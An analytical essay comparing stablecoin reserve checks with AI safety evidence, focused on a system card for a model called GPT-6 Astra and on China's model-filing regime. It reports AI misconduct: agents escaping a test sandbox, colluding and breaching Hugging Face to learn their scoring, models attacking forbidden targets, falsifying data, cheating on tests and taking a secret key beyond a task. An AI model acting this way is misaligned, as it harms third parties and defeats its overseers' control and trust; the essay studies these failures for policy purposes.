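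The other agencies are further behind. The Federal Reserve asked for comments on its proposal only in September (Campbell, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*, 2026). In November the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, sent rules to the White House for final approval (Keely, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*, 2026). One committee has adopted interim procedures for judging whether a state's regime is close enough to the federal one, but Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) describes much of the remaining work as still at the proposal stage. The evidence on how reserves fail therefore comes from before the Act.

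### Attestations and audits

An accountant can check an issuer in two different ways. In an attestation, the accountant checks a particular statement, such as "at midnight on 30 June we had 40.0 billion tokens outstanding and 40.1 billion dollars in reserve". The accountant reads the number of tokens from the ledger, asks the banks to confirm the balances, and signs a report on whether the statement is correct.

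An audit covers a company's financial statements for a whole year. The auditor looks at income, debts and cash flows as well as assets, and considers how the company controls its money. An attestation can be just as rigorous about the statement it covers. The monthly examination in the Act is the stricter kind of attestation, but it covers much less than an audit.

Suppose an issuer has 100 tokens outstanding and only 70 dollars. It borrows 30 dollars from a sister company on 30 June and repays them on 1 July. An attestation for 30 June could truthfully report 100 dollars in reserve. An auditor would be much more likely to find the loan, because it would appear among the company's debts and its dealings with related companies.

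The Act deals with part of this problem. The issuer in the example would be breaking the law on all the other days of June, and a government examiner might notice. But the executives certify that the monthly report is accurate, and it would be. The Act requires an annual audit only of issuers with more than $50 billion in tokens outstanding, and it exempts those that already report to the securities regulator. When Trump signed the Act, only Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC were that large.

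### Tether's missing dollars

Tether launched USDT in 2014 and told customers that it held a dollar in the bank for each token. In October 2021, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, found that Tether had held enough ordinary currency in its accounts to back its tokens on only 27.6 per cent of the days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018.

The reserves also included unsecured receivables, meaning money owed to Tether without collateral. Tether had promised routine professional audits, but no one had audited the reserves. Until at least 2018, Tether tracked the reserves by hand, and the records were not up to date, according to Fortune (2021).

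Like the borrowed 30 dollars in the example above, money was moved in shortly before a check of Tether's reserves. Verdict reports from the CFTC's findings that Bitfinex, an exchange affiliated with Tether, transferred $382 million into a bank account just before an accounting firm checked the reserves in September 2017. The firm could count the money correctly and still give readers a poor idea of what Tether usually held.

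Tether paid $41 million without admitting or denying the findings. It maintained that its tokens had always been fully backed, though not always in cash, according to Blockworks' *Tether Settles with CFTC for $42.5M*. The findings and Tether's claim conflict less than they seem to, because nobody had defined what counted as backing. A receivable has value as long as the debtor can pay, but the debtor may be an affiliate that runs out of money in the same crisis that leads holders to redeem their tokens. The Act's list of permitted assets defines what counts as backing for American issuers.

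USDT traded close to a dollar for most of the sample period, so the market price gave little warning of the shortfall.

### USDC and the failed bank

USDC's problem in March 2023 was different, because its reserve existed. Its issuer, Circle, kept about $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion reserve at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and it failed on Friday 10 March. Federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Circle disclosed its deposit that night, and on Saturday USDC fell to about 87 cents.

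The price fell further than the loss of the deposit would have justified. If Circle had lost the entire $3.3 billion, the remaining $36.7 billion would still have covered about 92 cents per token. But the banks were closed for the weekend, so holders could not redeem normally, and they didn't know which other banks might fail. On Sunday the government announced that it would protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, and USDC was back near a dollar on Monday.

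An attestation would not have prevented this, since the dollars were where Circle said they were, but a rule about where issuers keep their money might have. The OCC's new rule limits an issuer's exposure to a single counterparty to 40 per cent of its reserve, with some exceptions, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. Circle had about 8 per cent of its reserve at Silicon Valley Bank, so it would have met this limit.

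Other parts of the rule address a run more directly. The issuer must keep at least 5 per cent of the reserve immediately available and generally redeem tokens within two business days. If holders ask to redeem more than 10 per cent of the tokens within 24 hours, the issuer must tell the OCC, and it needs approval to take longer than the two days. In 2023, the government's guarantee ended the panic.

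### Paxos mints 300 trillion dollars

On 15 October 2025 Paxos, which issues the stablecoin PYUSD for PayPal, minted 300 trillion tokens by mistake. Each was supposed to represent one dollar, so their total face value was about ten times the annual output of the American economy. Paxos destroyed them 22 minutes later.

The likely cause was a units error, according to Falk's *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* (the actual amount was 300 trillion). The ledger counts PYUSD in millionths of a token, so minting 300 million tokens means entering 300 trillion units, unless the software does the multiplication. Falk thinks it highly likely that the employee and the software both multiplied by a million. Paxos described the cause only as a "technical error", according to The Block's *Paxos mistakenly mints $300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum, citing tech error* (2025).

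No customer lost money, and Paxos could burn the tokens because they were still at its own address. But the ledger had no check that compared the mint order with the reserve. Falk lists simple precautions, such as limits per transaction or per day, or requiring several people to sign for large amounts. He also asks why an address that Paxos used for everyday transfers could mint tokens at all.

The public could see the error at once because anyone can read the ledger. Bloomberg's *Paxos Mistakenly Issues $300 Trillion of PayPal Stablecoin* (2025) notes that the transactions were visible on a public website. A month-end report would have missed the error. Outsiders can count a stablecoin's tokens at any time, but they usually have to wait for the issuer's next report to learn about the dollars backing them.

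### Comparing a reserve with safety evidence

A stablecoin's examiner compares the tokens issued with the reserves behind them, both in dollars. If 36.7 billion dollars back 40 billion one-dollar tokens, the shortfall is 3.3 billion dollars, and holders can work out the most they could lose from it. AI safety has no agreed unit. A developer may have run 50 evaluations, but nobody can say whether the model needed 40 or 400. Nor can anyone add a good result on biological weapons to a bad one on hacking. The numerical risk thresholds that Wasil and colleagues proposed would supply a unit if someone could measure a model against them.

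A legislature could publish a list of acceptable evidence, as Congress did for reserve assets. This would stop developers from presenting whatever evidence they happened to have, which is roughly what Tether did with its reserves. But the value of a test report may depend heavily on who ran the test and which version of the model they tested, whereas a Treasury bill is worth about the same whoever holds it and has a market price every working day.

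The same reserve that proves a token is sound also compensates its holders if the issuer fails, and under the Act they come ahead of other creditors. Safety evidence can't compensate anyone. If a model with an excellent safety case causes a disaster, the safety case turns out to have been wrong, and the victims can't collect anything from it.

Another difference, at least as important, is that a copied model works without its developer. A token moved to another ledger is useless because its value comes from the issuer's promise to redeem it. Paxos could take 22 minutes to correct its mistake because the tokens never left its address. If a developer published the wrong weights, strangers might have copies within that time.

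A model that runs only on its developer's servers is more like a stablecoin, because the developer keeps control of it. A law could therefore copy the Act's rule on freezing tokens and allow developers to offer a model only if they can withdraw it when lawfully ordered to. A developer that publishes a model's weights could not meet this requirement.

Other parts of the Act would work for AI even without a unit of safety. A law could make a named executive certify each safety report, with prison for knowingly lying, and could make the developer's duties continue after approval. It could also guard against a developer giving evaluators a model with stricter safeguards than its customers will get, the AI equivalent of Bitfinex's $382 million. Checking the version that customers use, on dates the developer doesn't choose, would make this harder. The evaluator would still have to decide how much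 evidence is enough, whereas Congress set the requirement for stablecoin reserves at "at least 1 to 1".

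## GPT-6 Astra and what safety evidence can show

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The card includes results from a British government institute and several private testing firms as well as OpenAI's own. Before the launch, an internal safety group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

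All the evidence for a stablecoin reserve supports one claim, that the dollars match the tokens. OpenAI needed evidence for several very different claims, including that Astra can break into well-defended software and that it won't do so without authorisation. A single successful break-in proves that Astra has the ability, but no number of tests without an unauthorised break-in quite proves that it won't attempt one. Much of the difficulty with AI safety evidence comes from this difference.

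### The Critical designation

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed it, the first of its models to do so.

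Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI didn't fully trust the score, because the model could have read about these flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test.

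OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra got into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

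The security firm Irregular ran its own tests, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware and Sol solved 34. On easy challenges, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The outside evidence therefore confirms a large jump in ability, while the claim about hardened systems depends on OpenAI's own experiments. A company has little reason to exaggerate that claim, since the designation obliges it to add safeguards.

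The designation did not forbid release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then deployed the model broadly. At first, it reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers, with a programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. When OpenAI asked Astra to write demonstration exploits, the model completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks under the default safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access, yet a certificate that named only "GPT-6 Astra" would cover both settings.

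### Seven claims and their outside checks

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven claims about Astra, some of which use technical terms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or document for an AI agent to read. An aligned model acts as its developer and users intend. A model is monitorable if overseers can tell from its written reasoning and actions when it misbehaves.

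Besides Irregular, the outside testers were the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI systems; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attackers; and four private firms that tried to jailbreak the model.

| OpenAI's claim | Main tests by OpenAI | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
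| Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity | Benchmarks; supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | Irregular found a large gain, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| It resists jailbreaks better than Sol | It refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks (Sol: 59%) | The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria; in SecureBio's tests Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse (Sol: 66.2%) |
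| It is better aligned than Sol | Tests of whether it respects restrictions; a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks | AISI saw attacks on out-of-scope targets in simulations; Apollo considered its own results weak evidence |
| OpenAI monitors it broadly for misaligned actions | A description of the system, with a warning that it can miss such actions | None reported |
| It is less monitorable than Sol | Another model tried to work out from Astra's reasoning and actions what it had done | AISI measured related abilities, but not whether monitoring fails in practice |
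| It behaves more responsibly in browsing and office work | Harmful outcomes in 3.0% of simulated office tasks under the default policy (Sol: 8.0%) | With 15 attempts per scenario, Gray Swan's attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% (Sol: 27.0%) |
| It is safer in high-risk conversations | Difficult conversations, many drawn from real use, on subjects such as self-harm and violence | None reported |

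OpenAI published the fifth claim even though it counts against the company, which makes the other claims somewhat more believable. The outside checks were more limited than the table suggests. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of the model. AISI did not finish testing how Astra's abilities affect monitoring when the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own.

Even a simple test score can depend on how the tester counts refusals. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat. Its threshold for concern was 80 per cent, the level of expert consensus. Astra got 63 per cent right, but it had refused to answer many questions. As a precaution, OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90 per cent. This was sensible, since a jailbreak might remove the refusals. A law that set the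 limit at 80 per cent without specifying how to count refusals would let a less careful developer report the lower score.

### Two tests that rank the models differently

The third claim, that Astra is better aligned than Sol, is the one on which the inside and outside evidence conflict most.

One of OpenAI's tests used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI took the hardest exercises and planted a second copy of the string in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 per cent of runs.

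AISI placed Astra in simulated security exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In some runs the model began a supply-chain attack, trying to slip malicious code into software that other people download. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nobody came to harm. AISI published its comparison on 28 September, almost four weeks after Astra's release, and concluded that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

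Both tests measure whether a model will attack something outside its assignment when the assignment is too hard. Astra looks much better than Sol on OpenAI's test and much worse on AISI's. Both results can be correct, because a model may have learned to leave one kind of forbidden target alone but not another. "Better aligned" is therefore too broad a description of what OpenAI showed. The company concedes part of this, noting that its test covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

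The wording of the task also mattered. In results that OpenAI included in the system card, AISI saw the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A developer could therefore truthfully say that Astra attacks bystanders in 0.4, 12 or 29.2 per cent of such exercises. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but ordinary users often give vague ones. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use.

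### What zero failures can prove

Several of OpenAI's tests ended without a single failure. How much this proves depends on the number of tests.

A model that fails in a fraction *p* of its uses has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row. If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 less than 5 per cent of the time.

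The general formula comes from setting the chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p*:

1. (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Apollo, for example, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether Astra falsified the data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs. The formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/20,000, or about one in 6,700 runs, though the true rate could be far lower, or zero.

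A failure rate of one in 6,700 would be excellent for a human research assistant, but a model used a billion times a day would fail about 150,000 times a day at that rate. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, a billion daily uses could produce a thousand failures a day, which would be a nuisance if they were wrong data labels but a catastrophe if they were supply-chain attacks.

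Three million is a large number of tests, but running them may be feasible. If each took a day on one machine, 8,200 machines could finish them in a year. But testing alone can't support claims about the very worst events. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for a mass-casualty event was one in ten million per year. By the same formula, a developer would have to observe 30 million years of operation without such an event.

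### Repeated tests of the same thing

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. AI tests usually fall short of both assumptions.

Apollo's 20,000 runs all came from one simulated task. We can learn a good deal from them about how Astra behaves in that task, but very little about whether it would, for example, falsify a company's accounts. Suppose users bring a model 100 equally common kinds of task and it always fails at one kind and never at the others, so its true failure rate is 1 per cent. Testers pick 50 of the kinds at random and run each 200 times. They have a 50 per cent chance of missing the kind it fails at. If they miss it, they will have 10,000 tests without a failure, and the formula will put the failure rate below 0.03 per cent.

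Failures in use aren't independent either. If one person finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards and posts it online, thousands of others can use it the same afternoon. Attackers also choose their inputs, so they may repeatedly trigger a weakness that ordinary users would hit once in ten million conversations.

OpenAI's test closest to real use replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn, while another model simulated the responses of the files and programs they were working with. OpenAI counted serious misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, and found 73 for Sol and 34 for Astra, or about 630 per million tasks for Astra. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key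 from a running service and used it to read messages under that service's identity.

The replay shows the models' behaviour in much more varied conditions than a single artificial task, but OpenAI's engineers are not typical users, and the company regards the result mainly as a guide to internal risk. The imitation was also imperfect. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the replayed one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

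Some of the drop from 73 to 34 could come from weaker detection, because OpenAI identified misaligned actions by having a model examine Astra's reasoning, and its fifth claim is that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's did. Weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Astra also did better in the simulated office tasks, where OpenAI counted harmful outcomes.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, because the model may solve a different problem from the one the tester intended. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and every model it examined for this behaviour attempted it. Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI is retiring one of its biology tests partly because early versions of the model noticed a label in the test's software revealing that only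 one of the five candidate answers was right.

On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and rejects any general claim about alignment that rests on counts from mundane tasks. It makes the same criticism of Anthropic. This position seems too strong for the comparison between Astra and Sol, where the counts are some evidence about everyday coding, but it is fair for the rare situations that people worry about most.

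### Hidden objectives

More realistic tests would at least partly address many of these problems. A position paper from May 2026 raises a deeper objection. It argues that behavioural tests cannot verify claims like the absence of hidden objectives, though it concedes that they can support narrower ones.

A hidden objective is a goal that a model acquired in training and that its developer doesn't know about. A model might behave well because it has the goals its developer wanted, or because good behaviour happens to serve some other goal for now. If these two kinds of model would act identically in every test, we can't tell from the results which kind we have.

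Suppose experts think there is a one in ten chance that a new model has a hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective would pass every test as often as a model without one, the chance is still one in ten after a million passes. But if the hidden objective would show up once in every 1,000 runs, a model that had one would get through 10,000 runs without any sign of it only about 0.005 per cent of the time. After 10,000 clean runs, the experts could therefore lower their estimate to roughly one in 200,000.

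The dispute is therefore about whether a hidden objective would ever show during testing. Developers who rely on behavioural tests must assume that it would show often enough for them to detect. Critics answer that nobody knows how often it would show, and that it could stay hidden until the model reaches a situation no tester thought of. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case took a similar view. Evidence from a model's internal workings might one day settle the question, but researchers can't yet read a model's goals from its weights.

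The critics accept narrower claims, which are still useful. One example is the claim that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of a particular set of cyber jailbreaks, which a second tester could check using the same prompts. They also accept claims that a model can do something dangerous, since one success is enough to prove it.

### The case for safety cases

People who favour safety cases reply to critics that a developer may not need to prove that its model has no hidden objectives, because it can instead try to show that the model couldn't do serious harm even if it had one.

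For older models, developers could argue that the system lacked the ability to cause serious harm. OpenAI can't argue this for Astra in cybersecurity, because it has just announced that Astra has that ability, so it has to argue that its safeguards are adequate. For instance, it might claim that a model running inside a particular test environment cannot reach the internet. An engineer can test that claim without knowing the model's goals, by checking the network connections, trying to get out of the environment, and looking for flaws in the software that encloses the model.

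A safety case also requires a developer to connect its results to a conclusion. OpenAI presents dozens of test results for Astra, and a reader can't easily see which ones the release decision depended on. If the developer had to justify the release with claims A, B and C, a reviewer who refuted B could see how that affected the case for release. The developer would also have to specify the intended use, which discourages unqualified claims such as "better aligned".

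Developers can also use the method before release. Buhl and colleagues want developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count training as part of development. OpenAI has taken up the idea for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The critics' objection still applies, but in a different form. An argument from safeguards fails if the model can defeat them, and the better a model is at breaking into software, the harder it is to be sure that it can't break out. In a test that OpenAI based on the kinds of software it uses in its own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, while Sol had succeeded against one. The company says it has further layers of protection beyond these programs. I would still find an argument from safeguards more persuasive than a long record of good behaviour, because outsiders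 can inspect its weak points. But whoever makes the argument has to get the facts about the safeguards right, and OpenAI had them wrong in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running on difficult ExploitGym problems escaped the exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

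METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercise was scored. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and no malicious user was involved. Axios reports that the head of Anthropic's frontier red team told his staff to remember the attack as "the first true AI safety incident".

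OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, its customers had a safer version of its technology than its own researchers were using. This is because testers can't find out how dangerous a model is without removing the safeguards that would hide its abilities. Safety evidence therefore often comes from the riskiest version of a model.

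Outside testers face the same problem. During a routine test, AISI found agents doing things it had not sanctioned, which it described as "possible, sustained, and new". The agents' task was to attack three simulated networks. OpenAI explains that AISI had given them live internet access, to bring their conditions closer to a human attacker's, and had turned off the cyber safeguards. Two of the 19 events involved Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. A law that requires more testing before release will also lead to more of these events unless it sets standards for test environments.

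### Deployment inside the company

A rule that applied only at public release would not have prevented the July breach, because the agents were working inside OpenAI and harmed another company without any product launch.

In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It encrypted saved versions of Astra and extended monitoring to all internal work in which the model uses tools, with alerts to staff who can stop it. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees may use it, and a period of restricted use once it passes.

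Those tests amount to a release condition for internal deployment. OpenAI can identify the model, state what it must pass, and keep it switched off until it does. But the arrangement doesn't include a checker from outside OpenAI. The company's written commitments to regulators are also narrower for internal use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

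An outside authority would find internal deployment hard to police, since a company can start it by giving a few engineers access. A law would need a definite trigger, such as the first time a developer lets a model above a certain level of capability use tools or a network. It would also need to give inspectors the right to see the company's records. Developers would object, with some justification, that they can't produce evidence about a model without running it. The law could allow for this by setting conditions on the test environment first and requiring evidence about the model later.

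Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests showed that the model wasn't ready for release, although they could never have proved it safe. OpenAI made the decision to shelve the model itself, whereas the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI could also reverse its decision without anyone else's approval, and a company may still run a model internally after shelving its release.

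## China's security assessment before public release

OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra was ready for the public, but in mainland China a company needs government clearance before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The company tests the model, gives the results and some working test accounts to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and waits for a filing number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had one, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

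### The Interim Measures of 2023

The system's legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect that August. They require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that, for example, incites subversion or promotes terrorism. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator.

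Read literally, Article 17 imposes a filing duty and doesn't require the provider to wait for an answer before launching. It refers to an older regulation on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Under that regulation, a company files within ten working days of starting its service.

The CAC made the requirement stricter in practice. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise drew on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The older algorithm filing was largely a formality, but generative AI services also had to go through a second procedure, in which the authorities tested the model, often several times. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

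Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagreed about whether this requirement amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had made registration work like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The procedure that local governments now describe supports Sheehan's account, at least for companies that offer their own models.

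### Who must file

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services offered through an API. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been exempt because they were part of an internal test.

Nobody has precisely defined "public opinion properties". In practice the phrase covers ordinary chatbots and image generators, and some people in the industry told Bit Wise that it had been applied to products meant only for business customers. Mok (2024) explains in *Shanghai Municipal Cyberspace Administration, Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing* that a company applies to its local office, so a firm in Shanghai applies to the Shanghai regulator.

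A company that builds on another company's filed model follows a lighter procedure. If a travel agency connects its booking app to such a model through an API, it only has to register the app with the local regulator and doesn't submit an assessment report. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security said in December 2026 that the agency in this example would itself be a service provider, with its own duty to assess safety. The bureau rejected the conclusion many firms have drawn from the lighter procedure, that safety is the model developer's responsibility.

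### From test account to filing number

Guangzhou's industry bureau sets out the procedure for a company with its own model in an official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

1. The company gets a filing form from the provincial office of the internet regulator.
2. It assesses its own service and writes a report.
3. It submits the form and the report, along with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its content filters on and some with them off.
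4. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it, or corrects the papers, and resubmits.
5. The national regulator reviews everything again. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

The test accounts make this full verification, because officials can question the model themselves. With the filters off, they can also see how much of its good behaviour comes from the model itself. But outsiders don't know what the officials ask. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, which they did not name.

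The Interim Measures give the regulator no deadline, and a filing is not approved automatically if the regulator doesn't respond, whereas an American stablecoin issuer's application is approved after 120 days of silence. In Beijing, 216 models had completed the process by February 2026, and the average filing time had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city's regulator had started giving companies one-to-one guidance.

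The strictness of the review is hard to judge because the government publishes only the successes. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some companies may repeat this process for a long time. A Chinese news outlet estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had registered, but this isn't a pass rate, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch anything.

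### Services without a number

A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws don't cover the violation, officials can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For a service offered from abroad, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

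Much of the enforcement goes through platforms. The lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT without Chinese permits. The store cited earlier rules on synthetic media. Apps must now display the name and number of the filed model they use, so an app store or a rival can easily spot an app that doesn't.

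In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign whose targets included unfiled models. In Shanghai, officials had 15 large platforms search for unfiled AI products, unauthorised face and voice cloning, and advertising for either. By June the city's platforms had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents and acted against over 1,400 accounts, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in its first phase. These totals combine missing filings with other offences, so they don't show how many services were unfiled, but they do suggest that many providers launch without filing.

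### Question banks and pass rates

A national standards committee, TC260, spelled out what the assessment should contain in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed it in November 2025: the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Both use the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, and both list the same 31 risks. The main numbers did not change:

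| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items checked by people, 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

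The third test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every political question. The model must answer nearly all of the test's questions, which have to cover subjects including China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups.

In the 2025 standard, only the 90 per cent figure appears among the requirements. The question bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference".

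The company also writes its own questions, which it should update at least once a month. Letting companies write the questions is a weakness, because the standard separately encourages them to improve a model with a bank of risky questions and then retest it. If a company reused those questions in its final assessment, a good result might show only that the model had learned the answers. The regulator's own testing offers some protection against this.

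### What a 90 per cent pass rate permits

A model passes even if it gives prohibited answers to 100 of 1,000 risky questions. That sample is large enough to measure a failure rate of around 10 per cent. A model with a true rate of 12 per cent would pass no more than about three times in a hundred. Proving that a failure is extremely rare takes far more tests, as the calculations for Astra showed.

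China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026). If each of them asked one question a day, and one question in 1,000 were as risky as those in the test, models would receive 700,000 risky questions a day. Models that had only just passed would give prohibited answers to 70,000 of them. The pass mark applies to a model's raw output, before the company's filters, and filters that caught 99 per cent of these answers would leave 700 a day. A government may be able to tolerate that many insults or false rumours, but could hardly accept 700 usable recipes for a nerve agent.

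The 90 per cent pass mark also applies to the average across all the risks. The promotion of terrorism may account for as few as 50 of the 2,000 questions, in which case a model that failed all 50 and no others would score about 97.5 per cent. It could probably pass the refusal test too, where the same risk may account for as few as 20 of the 500 questions. An official who tried the model would presumably notice the problem, but the scores alone would not reveal it.

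### The 31 risks

The first eight risks on the list concern "core socialist values" and include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine more are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services like medicine.

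The list has no category for helping to make weapons, writing malware or escaping human control. Some dangerous answers would presumably count as a threat to national security or to someone's health, but a company can meet the standard without measuring whether its model could help build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI's evidence about Astra largely concerned abilities like these.

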